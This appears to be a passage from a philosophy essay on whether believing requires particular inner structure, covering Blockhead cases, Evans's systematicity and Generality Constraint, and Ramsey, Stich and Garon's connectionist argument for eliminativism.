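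The brainless twin is harder to imagine than the one with a network. You can say where you left your keys last night, even if you haven't thought about them since. Your twin can too, but nothing inside him has kept a record, so last night's experience must affect what he says today without leaving any trace in between. Anyone who thinks that experiences necessarily consist in brain processes will also deny that the twin could have them. Pautz answers that even if our experiences consist in brain processes, another possible creature's might not. His objection to the one-state-per-belief condition doesn't depend on this case, because the network twin has a brain.

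David Chalmers suggested the third case. Suppose you do think in a language of thought, and for ten seconds its words for red and green swap places throughout your cognitive system. The way grass and tomatoes look to you doesn't change. You would still accept "the grass looks green" and insist that your beliefs about how things look haven't changed.

You have an inner sentence for each belief both before and during the swap, so Williams can say that you have beliefs, but his theory may assign you the wrong ones. On his theory, inner words have whatever meanings make you most rational overall, even if those meanings make you very irrational on a particular occasion. The word that usually means red might therefore go on meaning red for those ten seconds, and you would secretly believe that grass looked red. Pautz thinks it is quite clear that your beliefs stay the same and only the symbols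 change. In an earlier version, a starving man eats vanilla ice cream for the first time, and a sentence meaning that it tastes bitter and disgusting briefly enters his belief box. He goes on eating and enjoying it, and Pautz thinks he obviously still believes that it tastes good.

This seems right because the swap in your head is like a library exchanging its codes for history and geology in the catalogue and on the shelves at the same moment. Readers would find their books as before, and nobody would say that the catalogue was now wrong. Lewis's defective calculator does not support the opposite view, because it is malfunctioning, whereas the swap leaves everything working.

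Williams's reply to Pautz doesn't address the swap. He could avoid attributing the secret belief to you by interpreting the words according to how you use them during those ten seconds. He would then have to say when a word's long history matters to its meaning.

### A conscious creature with a lookup table

Williams accepts Pautz's main point about the twins. He finds it plausible that a creature could have beliefs without having a separate state for each one. He therefore drops the claim that any believer must have one state per belief, and revises his account to allow for thinkers with different inner structures.

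Williams rejects the claim that hidden facts are irrelevant. If they were, every possible creature that shared all of Sally's surface facts would share her beliefs, whatever was going on inside it. He describes one that he thinks would not. It has Sally's conscious experiences, does what she does and accepts the same sentences, but it works by a giant lookup table. Williams calls it pseudo-Blockhead and says it is "still as dumb as a toaster" despite its rich experience.

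This case is more informative than the original Blockhead, which lacks several things that people have. Pseudo-Blockhead is conscious, so if it has no beliefs, there must be some other reason. But it is much less obvious that it has no beliefs than that the original has none. Unlike a toaster, it feels surprise, and it might hear itself thinking that the museum closes on Mondays, that today is Monday, and that there is no point in going. Schwitzgebel would presumably say that it believes the museum is closed, as long as it had all the relevant tendencies. One could doubt that anything with a lookup table would have such experiences, but Pautz can't easily rely on that doubt, since he asks us to accept a twin whose experiences depend on no inner workings at all.

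Pautz has a better answer, which Williams anticipates. Pautz counts causal and inferential links between experiences, actions and accepted sentences as surface facts. In ordinary people, one thought leads to another, and seeing a tomato leads to reaching for it. Pseudo-Blockhead's whole conscious state selects an entry in the table, and that entry produces whatever comes next. Its experience of the tomato has no effect separate from that of the birdsong it hears at the same time. So perhaps it doesn't share all the surface facts with ordinary people after all.

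Whether pseudo-Blockhead has a causal link between experience and action depends on what we mean by one. Suppose Sally's experience of the tomato makes her reach for it through a series of hidden brain states. If the link includes that series, or even just its structure, then it isn't a surface fact, and neither pseudo-Blockhead nor Pautz's brainless twin has it. If the experience only has to appear somewhere in the history of the action, then pseudo-Blockhead does have the link, because the experience is part of the total state that selects the entry.

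An intermediate proposal is that Sally's experience of seeing a tomato causes her to reach out if she wouldn't have done so without it. If Sally meets this condition, so does pseudo-Blockhead, because it has the same dispositions. To exclude it, we would have to require that seeing a tomato affects Sally in the same general way on many occasions, whatever else she is experiencing, and not through a different entry each time. The brainless twin could meet this requirement, since his experiences might affect his actions directly and regularly.

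This requirement probably doesn't concern only the surface, however. An observer couldn't tell from pseudo-Blockhead's behaviour that it failed the requirement, and pseudo-Blockhead couldn't tell by introspection. In a film of a billiard game, one ball seems to knock another into a pocket, although the image of the first ball has no effect on the image of the second. Pseudo-Blockhead's thoughts could seem to lead to one another in much the same way. So Pautz can either say that pseudo-Blockhead has Sally's beliefs or require a kind of causal organisation that experience and behaviour don't reveal. The second option would bring back a mild architectural condition, though one much weaker than requiring a separate state for every belief.

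### What it costs to exclude Blockhead

The original Blockhead is easier for Pautz to deal with. He says it has no beliefs because belief requires conscious experience, or at least the right causal and inferential connections to it, and Blockhead is an unconscious robot. He can't appeal to its lack of a separate state for each belief, since he rejects that condition. On his view, experience has to provide the starting point from which an interpreter assigns beliefs, but people don't have to be having an experience whenever they believe something.

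Blockhead also accepts sentences, in the sense that it produces them at the right moments, so Pautz has to explain why it doesn't believe them. He answers that a robot without experiences doesn't understand any words. To understand "167", Pautz says, one has to know what a number is, and this requires being able to experience numbers of things. He also thinks that an unconscious robot's beliefs would have no definite content, because many different interpretations of its perceptions, beliefs and desires would be equally good.

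Anyone who thinks there can be belief without experience will find Pautz's explanation too strong. A robot might not be conscious but still be organised much as we are, so that it stores what it learns, draws conclusions and uses the same information for many purposes. Block thought that his billion people with radios might be another example. Pautz has to say that such systems have no more beliefs than Blockhead. Someone who thinks the robot has beliefs and Blockhead doesn't needs another explanation, and the obvious one is that a system must work in the right way inside to have beliefs.

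Schwitzgebel suspects that people disagree about whether a being that behaved exactly like us but had no experiences would have beliefs. He thinks it would at best be an in-between case, because it would have one important part of the pattern but lack another. Applied to Blockhead, this view gives a less definite answer than either Block or Pautz wants.

Relying on consciousness also makes "surface" a slightly misleading word, because an observer has to infer Sally's experiences, even though they are obvious to her. If two robots behaved identically and only one was conscious, Pautz would say that only one had beliefs, and nobody could find out which by watching them. He objects to theories on which our beliefs depend on facts hidden from everyone, including the believer, but his own theory still makes them depend on facts hidden from everyone except the believer.

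### Could a creature without language believe in exact large numbers?

Pautz offers another argument for giving public sentences a role. He claims that a human with no language and only normal human experiences couldn't believe that there were exactly 1,920,762,973 grains of sand in front of her. Imagine Sally has a magical mechanism in her brain that detects exactly this number of grains and makes her scratch her head. We could explain the scratching by saying that she believes the number is 1,920,762,973 and wants to scratch her head whenever it is. But it only looks to her as if there is a lot of sand, and Pautz says she has no idea how many grains there are.

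Pautz makes the same point with smaller numbers. If a man without language keeps laying out three shells and stringing them into a necklace, he can see that there are three, so on the best interpretation he believes it. If he waves his arms only when a pile contains exactly 167 shells, he might believe that there are 167 and want to wave at 167, or wrongly believe that there are 168 and want to wave at 168. Nothing the man sees favours either interpretation, so Pautz concludes that he has neither belief. On modified interpretationism, the man could acquire such a belief only by learning number words. Pautz argues that Williams can't explain this limit, because a hidden inner language could in principle be as rich as any public one.

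Williams agrees that his theory allows such beliefs, but he denies that this is a problem. He imagines a creature without language who watches sheep enter a pen, remembers each one, and closes the gate after the eleventh. The number of sheep the creature wants in the pen changes with the flock, so closing the gate isn't a fixed reflex. If this creature can believe that there are eleven sheep, a creature with a vastly better memory could have an equally exact belief about millions. Each of its experiences could be as simple as ours, since it would only have to see one sheep at a time.

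Pautz and Williams could both be right about their own examples. Sally's mechanism responds to a number but gives her no reason to believe in it, and only makes her scratch her head. Williams's creature has seen every sheep and can use the total for different purposes, but its reason for believing in the exact total depends on how it stores and combines its memories. Williams thinks hidden processing of this kind can make a belief reasonable, while Pautz thinks only conscious experience can provide reasons for beliefs that don't depend on language.

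## How much inner structure should be required?

Williams no longer requires a believer to have a separate inner state for each belief, but he still denies that a creature run by a lookup table has any beliefs. He therefore needs a weaker condition that the table fails but Pautz's network twin could meet. Philosophers have proposed conditions of different strengths. A weak one requires related responses to come from a shared process, not from a separate stored entry for each situation. A stronger one requires each belief to be a separate state that can act by itself. The most demanding requires thoughts to have parts that recur in other thoughts, as words recur in different sentences.

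### A hundred sentences or twenty words

The philosopher Gareth Evans invented a tiny language to show what it means for responses to come from a shared process. It has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence combines one of each, so there are a hundred sentences. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry, while "F" means "is bald" and "G" means "is happy". "Fa" therefore means that John is bald, and "Gb" that Harry is happy.

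Two hypothetical speakers, Rosa and Tom, could learn this language differently. Rosa learns it as a sailor might learn a hundred signal flags. She has a separate disposition for each sentence, and the one that lets her understand "Fa" has nothing to do with the one for "Ga". Tom has one disposition for each of the twenty words, plus a rule for combining them: a sentence is true if the person its name stands for is as its predicate describes. Both give the hundred sentences the same meanings, so we couldn't tell them apart by asking what the sentences mean.

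As Budding (2025) explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, W. V. Quine thought that anyone who credits speakers with rules they can't state has to explain what makes one set of rules a speaker's own when another set also fits everything she says. Evans answered that the rules describe causes. According to Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, Evans held that a theory of what a speaker understands has to reflect the causal structure of the physical states, presumably brain states, that constitute her dispositions. The table shows how learning, damage and correction could provide evidence of that structure.

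| | Rosa: a hundred dispositions | Tom: twenty dispositions and a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learns only the sentences about John and the sentences about being bald | Understands those 19 sentences | Can work out the other 81 |
| Loses one disposition | Can't understand one sentence | Can't understand ten sentences |
| Finds out that "a" really stands for John's brother | Has to change ten dispositions | Has to change one |

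If a stroke left someone unable to understand the ten sentences about John but still able to understand the rest, we would have good reason to think that she was like Tom. Rosa could lose the same ten sentences by chance, but if the stroke destroyed ten of her dispositions at random, the odds against all ten being for sentences with the same name would be more than a trillion to one. The evidence would be weaker if Rosa's brain stored those ten dispositions close together.

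The philosopher Martin Davies added that correction can reveal a finer difference. A third speaker, Una, might have no general rule, because each of her ten dispositions for predicates includes its own instructions for combining with a name. If Tom and Una both discover that the sentences describe how people were yesterday, not today, Tom has to change only his rule, but Una has to change all ten dispositions.

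Learning and correction partly concern what people would do, so a superficialist can count them as surface facts. They are also easier to imitate than the effects of damage. Rosa might have a device that rewrites all ten sentences about John whenever she learns something new about his name. She would then correct herself just as Tom does, but damage to one of her dispositions would still affect only one sentence.

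### Shared processes

Davies used the same idea to define a condition he called causal systematicity. When several of a system's responses follow a common pattern, the system is causally systematic relative to that pattern if some component "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions" from input to output. Budding imagines a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". If the network is causally systematic, a single component might contribute to every answer about the Eiffel Tower, and changing it would change all those answers. If the network has memorised each sentence and its ending separately, a similar change would affect only one answer.

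A shared component isn't enough for causal systematicity unless it corresponds to the right pattern. Blockhead uses the same search procedure for everything it says, so the procedure doesn't explain what its replies about Mabel have in common that its replies about the weather lack. Blockhead therefore isn't causally systematic relative to what it says about Mabel.

So causal systematicity excludes Blockhead without requiring a separate state for each belief. But a thermostat also meets the condition, since the same metal strip controls what it does on every cold evening. A pocket calculator meets it relative to addition, if it adds all pairs of numbers by the same method.

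Even in humans, a causally systematic process can fall short of belief. English speakers form questions by following rules that most of them couldn't state, and Davies called this tacit knowledge. Budding notes two reasons to doubt that it involves beliefs. A speaker may lack the concepts needed to state the rules, and she uses her knowledge of them only for a narrow range of tasks, such as forming sentences. Evans made a similar contrast between a person who believes that some food is poisonous and a rat that merely avoids it. The person can use her belief to warn a friend or murder a rival, as well as to stay healthy.

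This suggests a better version of the weak condition, which requires a believer to have shared states that can serve many different aims, depending on what else it believes and wants. The thermostat's strip serves only one aim. This version is close to the belief role, but it applies to a system's states in general and doesn't require a separate state for each belief. A region of a mental map could meet it by guiding many different journeys.

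### Beliefs that act one at a time

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, think that common sense is committed to something stronger, which they call propositional modularity. According to this thesis, beliefs and other propositional attitudes are:

- **functionally discrete**, so that a person can gain or lose one of them by itself, and one can be active while another is not;
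- **semantically interpretable**, so that each has a content; and
- **causally active**, so that they help to produce other attitudes and, in the end, behaviour.

We might say, for example, that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys were in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He could have reached this conclusion by thinking about the hotel, the train or both. Ramsey and colleagues say common sense assumes that there is typically a fact about which beliefs he used.

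Most psychological models of memory before the late 1980s easily fit this assumption. Some represented each remembered proposition as a separate point in a web of labelled links, so one could delete the proposition that cats have paws without changing the rest of the web. Ramsey and colleagues wanted to show that a different kind of model could store propositions without having a separate part for each one.

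They used a connectionist network, in which simple units pass numbers to each other along connections of different strengths. Their Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each proposition as a string of 16 ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the feature. "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network to judge 16 propositions, ten true and six false, by repeatedly adjusting its connections to reduce its errors. They stopped training when its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not among the 16.

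If each unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, Network A has 68 connections. Each of the five hidden and output units also has a bias, a number added to its input. So 73 numbers store all the information the network has about the sixteen propositions, and many of them affect every answer. No connection or group of connections seems to be the network's record that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it made no sense to ask whether that record helped produce a particular answer.

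They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". Many of its connections and biases were different from those of Network A, but none of the differences could be identified as the added proposition. Their argument can be stated in four steps:

1. Common sense takes beliefs to be separate, meaningful states, each of which can act while others don't.
2. Networks like A and B contain no states of this kind.
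3. So if such networks are the correct model of human memory, nothing in human memory is what common sense takes a belief to be.
4. The difference would be so great that we should conclude that there are no beliefs, not just that we were wrong about what they are like.

The conclusion, that beliefs don't exist, is called eliminativism. Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that it would follow if the right kind of network turned out to be the correct model. Such a network must spread its information widely and have hidden units that don't stand for anything recognisable. It must also be a rival to older theories of memory, not an account of how the brain carries out the processes they describe.

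The fourth step depends on a comparison with the history of science. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody thinks Copernicus showed that Ptolemy's planets didn't exist. By contrast, chemists concluded that there was no phlogiston, the substance that was supposed to explain burning, rather than identifying it with oxygen. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they have no general rule for telling the two kinds of case apart, and call it a judgement call. The philosopher William Lycan would treat belief like the planets, because he expects the word "belief" to refer to some kind of inner state that may have few of the features we usually attribute to beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues object that someone this tolerant could also say that phlogiston exists.

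### Separate states at a higher level

One objection to the second step is that we might find separate states in the network if we described it differently. Ramsey and colleagues consider a word processor that stores parts of a sentence at scattered addresses in its memory. Someone who looked at the addresses might not see where the sentence was, but someone who knew the system could delete it without affecting any other sentence. They concede that a similar hidden code in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but they think their critics need to give some reason to expect one.

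That is a fair reply, but information can be spread widely and still be separable. Where a flute and a drum play together on an old record, both shape the same groove. No part of the groove belongs to the drum alone, but an engineer with the right filter might be able to remove the drum and leave the flute. To find out whether Network A is like this, one would have to look for a change that reversed its answer about dogs and fur and left its other answers as they were. Examining the connections one at a time wouldn't show whether such a change exists.

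Comparing the two networks doesn't settle the question either. Networks usually start training with random connections, so two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions would probably differ in many places too. The differences between A and B could therefore have little to do with the proposition about fish eggs. But this variation supports Ramsey and colleagues' further point that countless networks could store the information that dogs have fur without sharing any interesting feature that can be described in terms of units and connections. Yet we ordinarily treat the people who believe that dogs have fur as a genuine psychological kind, about which we can make useful generalisations.

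A critic could reply that the networks have something in common at a higher level, such as the pattern of activity that the proposition produces. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Other propositions produce other sets of values, so perhaps each set is a separate belief. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these patterns don't last long enough. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has only one pattern of activity at a time, and only while it is processing an input.

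A more durable candidate for a belief, roughly as Block and Jackson suggested, is the network's disposition to produce a particular pattern when it receives a particular proposition. The network has all these dispositions at once, even when it isn't exercising them, just as a sugar lump is soluble even when it is dry. But Clouseau's belief about the hotel is supposed to be able to cause his conclusion while his belief about the train does nothing. Ramsey and colleagues can't see what it would mean for one of the network's dispositions to cause something while another does nothing, since the same connections are responsible for all of them.

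This seems right about Network A, but Network A is an odd model for Clouseau, who draws conclusions from several things he remembers. It receives one proposition and gives one answer. A larger network might recall the closed hotel and use that to draw a conclusion about the butler. We could then ask which patterns had occurred along the way, even if the same connections had produced them all. Each episode of remembering would be a separate state, even though the long-lasting beliefs would not be. That may be enough to explain how Clouseau could use one belief and not another.

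### Does common sense require separate states?

One can also reject the first step of the argument. Henry can't literally have forgotten only that his keys were in the refrigerator. If he has forgotten that, he has presumably also forgotten that they are in the kitchen, that they are colder than his wallet and that there is something made of metal near the milk. When we say that he has forgotten nothing else, perhaps we mean that he has forgotten nothing important about other subjects. An interpretationist can accept this, since Henry's overall state could change so that he no longer knew where the keys were but still knew the way to work.

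Clouseau is a harder case, because either belief alone would have led him to the same conclusion. But we can often find out someone's reasons from further facts about what he does, says and thinks. If Clouseau pictured the locked door of the hotel just before he accused the butler, or would telephone the hotel if challenged, these facts could make it true that he was relying on his belief about the hotel, even if he had no separate state for it. If no such facts favoured the hotel over the train, a superficialist would say that the question of which belief he relied on has no answer. This is only a minor problem for the view, since people often find it hard to say which of two good reasons persuaded them.

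Ramsey and colleagues could reply that when we give Clouseau's reason, we are trying to describe what went on inside him, not just to summarise what he did and thought. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, defends common sense against their argument without denying that common sense describes inner causes. This position is sensible. We can identify the cause of a power cut by saying that a storm brought down a line, without saying how the line was made or whether it carried one cable or several. In the same way, Clouseau's belief about the hotel could be an inner cause even if common sense had no theory about how his brain stored it.

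If common sense doesn't require separate states for belief, discovering that we lack them wouldn't show that we have no beliefs. But a two-factor theorist who wanted to require them couldn't claim that everyone already accepts the requirement. Pautz's network twin would then be a strong reason to reject the requirement, since the twin seems to believe that there is a tomato in front of him.

### Thoughts with recurring parts

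Many philosophers think that thoughts can't just be separate states with nothing in common. Evans gave this idea a precise form in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), where he called it the Generality Constraint. It requires that someone who can think that John is bald, and who knows what it would be for someone to be happy, can also think that John is happy. If she can think about Harry too, she must be able to think that Harry is bald. Evans allowed exceptions for combinations that make no sense, such as the thought that the number seven is bald.

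The constraint concerns what someone can think, not what she believes, since a person can consider whether Harry is bald without having an opinion. It implies that anyone with all twenty ideas in Evans's little language can think all hundred thoughts. Rosa has a hundred unrelated dispositions, but she can still think all hundred thoughts if understanding a sentence is enough to be able to think the thought it expresses. So we can't infer from the range of someone's thoughts what mechanism produces them.

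Evans would probably have said that Rosa doesn't have the idea of John. He thought that someone who thinks that John is bald uses two abilities, the ability to think about John and the ability to think of things as bald, and can use each of them in other thoughts. It should be no accident that a person who can think one of the ten thoughts about John can also think the other nine. In Rosa's case it is an accident, because she could have learned nine of the sentences and missed the tenth. But Evans denied that using these abilities had to involve manipulating inner symbols.

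Fodor made a stronger claim about mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that creatures who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. He thought the best explanation for this fact about actual minds was that their thoughts have word-like parts that they can rearrange. *Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma for connectionists that he and Zenon Pylyshyn based on this fact in 1988. If networks can't explain why thought is systematic in this way, connectionism is inadequate as a theory of how the mind works. If they explain it by implementing a language of thought, connectionism is not an alternative to the language of thought theory.

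The dilemma doesn't rule out a network that explains systematicity in some other way. We also need to know exactly what needs explaining. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) distinguishes four things people have meant by the systematicity of thought, and argues that the supposed conflict with networks can be resolved, although a harder challenge remains.

In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, Davies argued for a language of thought from the way common sense understands thoughts, concepts and inference. The argument goes roughly as follows. Anyone who has the concept of a widow is prepared to infer from the belief that Ann is a widow that Ann was married, and likewise for Beth or anyone else. If these inferences manifest a single concept, they should be caused by a common process, and the states they start from must share some property that sets it off. That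 property is much like a word, because it recurs in different thoughts and determines how the mind processes them.

This argument draws a conclusion about how the mind works from what it is to have a concept, and each step is open to question. A superficialist would deny that the inferences need a common cause, since someone who is prepared to draw all of them seems to have the concept already. Even if the inferences do have a common cause, it might be a property that is not much like a word, such as a particular position on a map or a similarity between patterns of activity that have no separable parts.

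Common sense may assume less inner structure than Davies suggests. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich agrees that we ordinarily take beliefs to be complex states with recurring components. The concept of water, for example, seems to be part of both the belief that Lake Michigan contains water and the desire for a glass of water. But he finds nothing in common sense to suggest that these complex states are sentences, or that we think in a systematic inner language.

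### Maps instead of sentences

A representation can have recurring parts without being a sentence, as maps do. A system that can show a river north of a mountain can usually also show the mountain north of the river, by rearranging the same symbols. As the Stanford entry on belief points out, such a system can also represent indefinitely many landscapes. So Fodor's observations about thought don't by themselves favour sentences over maps.

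Maps also seem to explain how people change many beliefs at once. If an explorer moves a mountain five kilometres north on her map, she automatically changes its distance from the coast and the direction of the path from the oasis. If she had stored these facts as sentences, she would have to work out which of the others to change. People don't seem to make this many inferences whenever they learn something. Sometimes, though, they fail to notice that a new belief conflicts with an old one, and this is easier to explain if they store the two separately. A single map can't show the mountain in two places. The explorer could have several maps, but she would then need a way to decide which to use and how to combine them.

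Some beliefs are also difficult to put on a map. Someone can believe there are lakes east of the mountain without having any idea how many there are or what shape they are. A sentence can leave these details open, but a map normally has to show particular lakes in particular places.

A more serious objection is that a detailed map seems to store every consequence of what it shows. A map with twenty landmarks settles 190 distances between them, and therefore almost 18,000 questions about which of two distances is greater. Someone who carried such a map in her head probably wouldn't have an opinion on each of them. Some consequences are also much harder to find. In the eighteenth century, people in Königsberg knew where the town's seven bridges were, but not whether anyone could take a walk that crossed each exactly once. Leonhard Euler proved that nobody could. An accurate map of the town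 would already have settled the question, but the townspeople didn't believe Euler's result before he proved it.

Stalnaker faces the same problem, because he represents a person's beliefs by the situations she hasn't ruled out. The walk is impossible in every possible situation where the bridges are where they are, so he seems to imply that anyone who knew where the bridges were already believed the walk was impossible. He could say that the townspeople had several incomplete pictures of the world that they hadn't put together. But someone could have all the relevant facts about seven bridges in mind at once and still not see the answer.

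A better reply is that people believe only what they can readily read off their map. Most of them could say at once whether a bridge was north of the cathedral, but not whether the walk was possible. On this view, belief depends on both the map and the skills and processes that use it. Belief also becomes somewhat vague, because there is no sharp line between reading something off a map and working it out. That may not be a serious disadvantage, since similar vagueness arises whatever format a mind uses. It is unclear, for example, whether someone who has never thought about giraffes on the Moon already believes that there are none.

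The map theory also makes it harder to rank the conditions by strength. A mind that used a single map would have shared processes and recurring parts, but no separate state for each belief. If such a mind could have beliefs, a system could meet the requirement of recurring parts without having separate states, unless the parts had to be arranged as sentences.

### Choosing a condition

If we require only that a believer's responses come from shared processes, human beings clearly pass, since no brain could hold a table like Blockhead's. So we can adopt the condition without worrying that neuroscientists will find that nobody has beliefs. But for the same reason, the condition would exclude very little that we are likely to meet. Even thermostats and calculators satisfy it, and so, probably, does Network A, which used what it had learned about dogs and cats to answer a new question about cats'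 legs. To deny that these simpler devices have beliefs, we would have to appeal to how little they can do, and interpretationists can already make that argument.

Requiring shared states to serve many aims would exclude more systems, but we would then have to say how many aims are enough. A rat that avoids a poisonous food might also learn to push it towards a rival. There seems to be no number of aims at which the rat's state becomes a belief, and someone who sympathises with Dretske could say that we are only deciding how to use the word "belief".

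Requiring separate states or inner sentences would draw a clearer line, but human beings might not meet the requirement. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that our memories worked like an enormous version of Network A, with no separate states at any level of description. Anyone who had made separate states a condition on belief would have to conclude that nobody had ever believed anything. Someone could instead argue that since we obviously have beliefs, our brains can't work like that. Ramsey and colleagues expected critics of connectionism such as Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome their argument for this reason. We can sometimes know a little about the brain this way, for example that something in it changes when we learn a telephone number. But it would be surprising if we could find out whether the brain stores information in sentences, maps or networks just by noticing that we have beliefs.

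## Can structure and interpretation be kept apart?

A two-factor theorist must be able to describe any inner structure she requires without saying what the believer's states are about. Otherwise her two conditions wouldn't be separate. Critics doubt she can. The usual descriptions of the belief role seem to mention content, and the theory might give a state content that doesn't suit its role. And if the inner states are detailed enough, their relations to each other may settle their content without any need for interpretation.

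### Describing the belief role

A state that plays the belief role comes from perception and inference and combines with desires to guide action. But we usually describe an inference as a step from one content to another. Suppose Sally believes that there are vines in the valley and infers that there are tomatoes there. A relation between the contents of these two beliefs seems to make this an inference, rather than just one state causing another. If so, we can't tell which states play the belief role until we know what they are about.

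Chalmers faces a similar objection in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, because he uses inferences to explain content. Fodor and others have argued that a concept's content explains its role in inference, so the role can't explain the content. Chalmers replies by distinguishing what someone ought to infer from what she is disposed to infer. What she ought to infer from a belief plausibly depends on the belief's content. Her dispositions could depend on more basic psychological facts, and he is willing to give up the common-sense idea that they depend on content. A two-factor theorist can say the same about the belief role if she describes it in terms of dispositions.

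She still has to describe those dispositions. She could use patterns like the one Sven followed when he wanted to visit New Zealand and so came to want a visa, which holds for other desires too. Senor calls these patterns variable generalisations. He thinks much of psychology consists of them, such as the finding that people often keep a theory even after learning that the evidence for it was false.

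Variable generalisations don't mention any particular content, but they apply only to states that have contents. To apply the one about Sven, we have to recognise that what he comes to want is also part of what he believed. To apply the finding about discredited evidence, we have to know which evidence supports which theory. A scientist who had no idea what a creature's states were about couldn't use either generalisation to pick out its beliefs.

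If the creature thought in a language of thought, she could use the shapes of its inner sentences instead. She might find two groups of sentences and a linking symbol, R, such that whenever the first group contains A and the second contains "A R B", B tends to join the first group. If perception mostly adds sentences to the second group, and sentences in the first tend to set off movements, then the first group probably contains the creature's desires and the second its beliefs. She could work this out without translating any of the sentences, although she would have a good idea that R meant something like "requires". A creature like Pautz's network twin, which has no separate states, might have no recurring shapes to follow, and nobody has explained what she should look for instead.

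We can sometimes also trade a difference in attitude for a difference in content. Suppose an inner state keeps a creature away from a shop. We could call it a belief that the shop is shut, or a rejection of the idea that the shop is open. If we reclassified all the creature's beliefs as rejections and reversed their contents, we would still be describing the same view of the world. In the same way, an accountant can record a debt as ten pounds that Ann owes Bob or as minus ten pounds that Bob owes Ann. This choice is harmless, but it means that a state's causal role doesn't always determine which attitude it is before we have chosen a content for it.

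Chalmers concedes in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* that the notions of inference and judgment presuppose that mental states are about something. At best, his theory explains why a concept has one content rather than another. Many two-factor theorists can accept the same limit, because an architectural condition can assume that the states are about something as long as it doesn't say what. Williams can't accept it, because he wants to explain representation in terms that don't presuppose it. He needs a description of the belief role that can be understood without the notion of content, and so far he has only assumed that there is one.

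### Can a state's role fail to suit its content?

Fodor raised what we can call the matching problem in *Psychosemantics* (1987). It applies to the older kind of two-factor theory, which divides content into a role in reasoning and a relation to the world. As Senor quotes him, Fodor objected that nothing in such a theory would stop a thought's causal connections from giving it the truth condition that dogs are animals while its role in reasoning gave it the truth condition that grass is purple.

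Fodor thought Twin Earth already provided an example in which the two factors conflict. Your double's thought "water is wet" has the same role in reasoning as yours, so judged by its role, it should be true if and only if water is wet. But XYZ causes it, so judged by its cause, it should be true if and only if XYZ is wet.

Senor replies that Fodor's opponents never said that the role supplies a truth condition. Block thought neither factor alone was enough for a content. For McGinn, the truth condition comes from a thought's relation to the world, and the role adds something about how the thinker represents it. Senor thinks the theory would be even worse than Fodor says if each factor did supply a truth condition. If the thought were true when either condition held, a traveller from Earth who looked at XYZ and thought "that's water" would be right. If it were true only when both held, you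 could be wrong to think that water is wet even though it is. If the two conditions were always the same, one factor would be superfluous.

This removes the contradiction but not all of the oddity. A state could have the right causal connections to dogs, yet make its owner reach for purple paint when she draws a lawn and never affect how she treats dogs. It is hard to see why anyone would call this a belief about dogs. Toribio makes a related complaint about theories that treat role and reference as independent. We need to refer to the world to explain why people who act on their beliefs generally succeed. Sally finds tomatoes because her belief is about tomatoes and sends her towards them, and a theory of content should explain why those two facts go together.

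Block suggested that a term's role determines how its reference depends on context. Toribio answers that this shows at most what sort of theory of reference suits the term. We would still need to know how the thinker's own abilities connect her to what she is thinking about.

Whether the problem affects theories that use structure to decide what counts as a belief depends on their account of content. Fodor's own theory of belief allows something similar, because a state in the belief box could be about dogs even if its owner never did anything sensible with it. This is consistent because, on his theory, only the causal connections supply a truth condition. Fodor can say that the woman with the purple paint has a belief about dogs and is extremely irrational.

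Williams avoids the problem more completely. On his theory, a state has its content partly because that content makes sense of the state's role, so the match between the two needs no separate explanation. His architectural condition requires only the general role that all beliefs share, which a state can have whether its content is that grass is purple or that dogs are animals. The interpreter chooses the content using the belief's more specific role, such as what leads to that particular belief and what it leads to.

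Even so, the best overall interpretation can fit badly on a single occasion, as it did when a pebble triggered the state that usually meant a lion. It can also fit badly with the contents of perception and action, which Williams fixes before interpretation begins. Suppose Sally wears spectacles that make everything appear to the left of where it is. At first she reaches too far to the left, but after a week she picks tomatoes without difficulty. If her visual states have kept their function, they still represent the tomatoes as further left than they are, although she now decides to reach where they actually are. An interpreter could make sense of this by crediting her with the belief that things are to the right of where they look, but that belief seems too sophisticated for someone who has merely got used to her spectacles. Williams could say instead that her visual states have acquired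 a new function, but he would then need a theory on which functions can change within a week.

### Inferences instead of interpretations

Chalmers has almost the opposite worry, that structure explains so much in Williams's theory that it leaves little for interpretation to explain. Earlier interpretationists assigned attitudes to people on the basis of their behaviour. Williams assigns contents to inner words that recur in many thoughts, so he can also use the relations between those thoughts. Chalmers thinks that anyone who assumes there are inner words should become an inferentialist, who explains what a symbol means by the inferences its owner makes with it. For example, Sally's inferences with her symbol for "and" would explain its meaning without mentioning the best interpretation of Sally as a whole.

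Inferentialists have to explain how thoughts come to be about the world, since inferences lead only from one thought to another. You could learn all the connections between words in a Hungarian dictionary and still not know what any of them referred to. In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, Chalmers therefore proposes two tiers of concepts. Those in the first tier get their content from something other than inference, such as perception, and those in the second get theirs from their inferential connections to the first tier and to each other. His candidates for the first tier include concepts of space, time, colour, number, consciousness and laws of nature, although he is unsure how all of these get their content.

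Chalmers thinks that combining two theories in this way has revived a field that stalled in the mid-1990s. Causal and functional theories of content were promising for perceptions of colour but hopeless for concepts like democracy. Inferentialism and interpretationism handled such concepts better, but they left perceptions and concepts alike with too many possible contents. He also sees Williams and Pautz as two-tier theorists, since both assign content to perception first.

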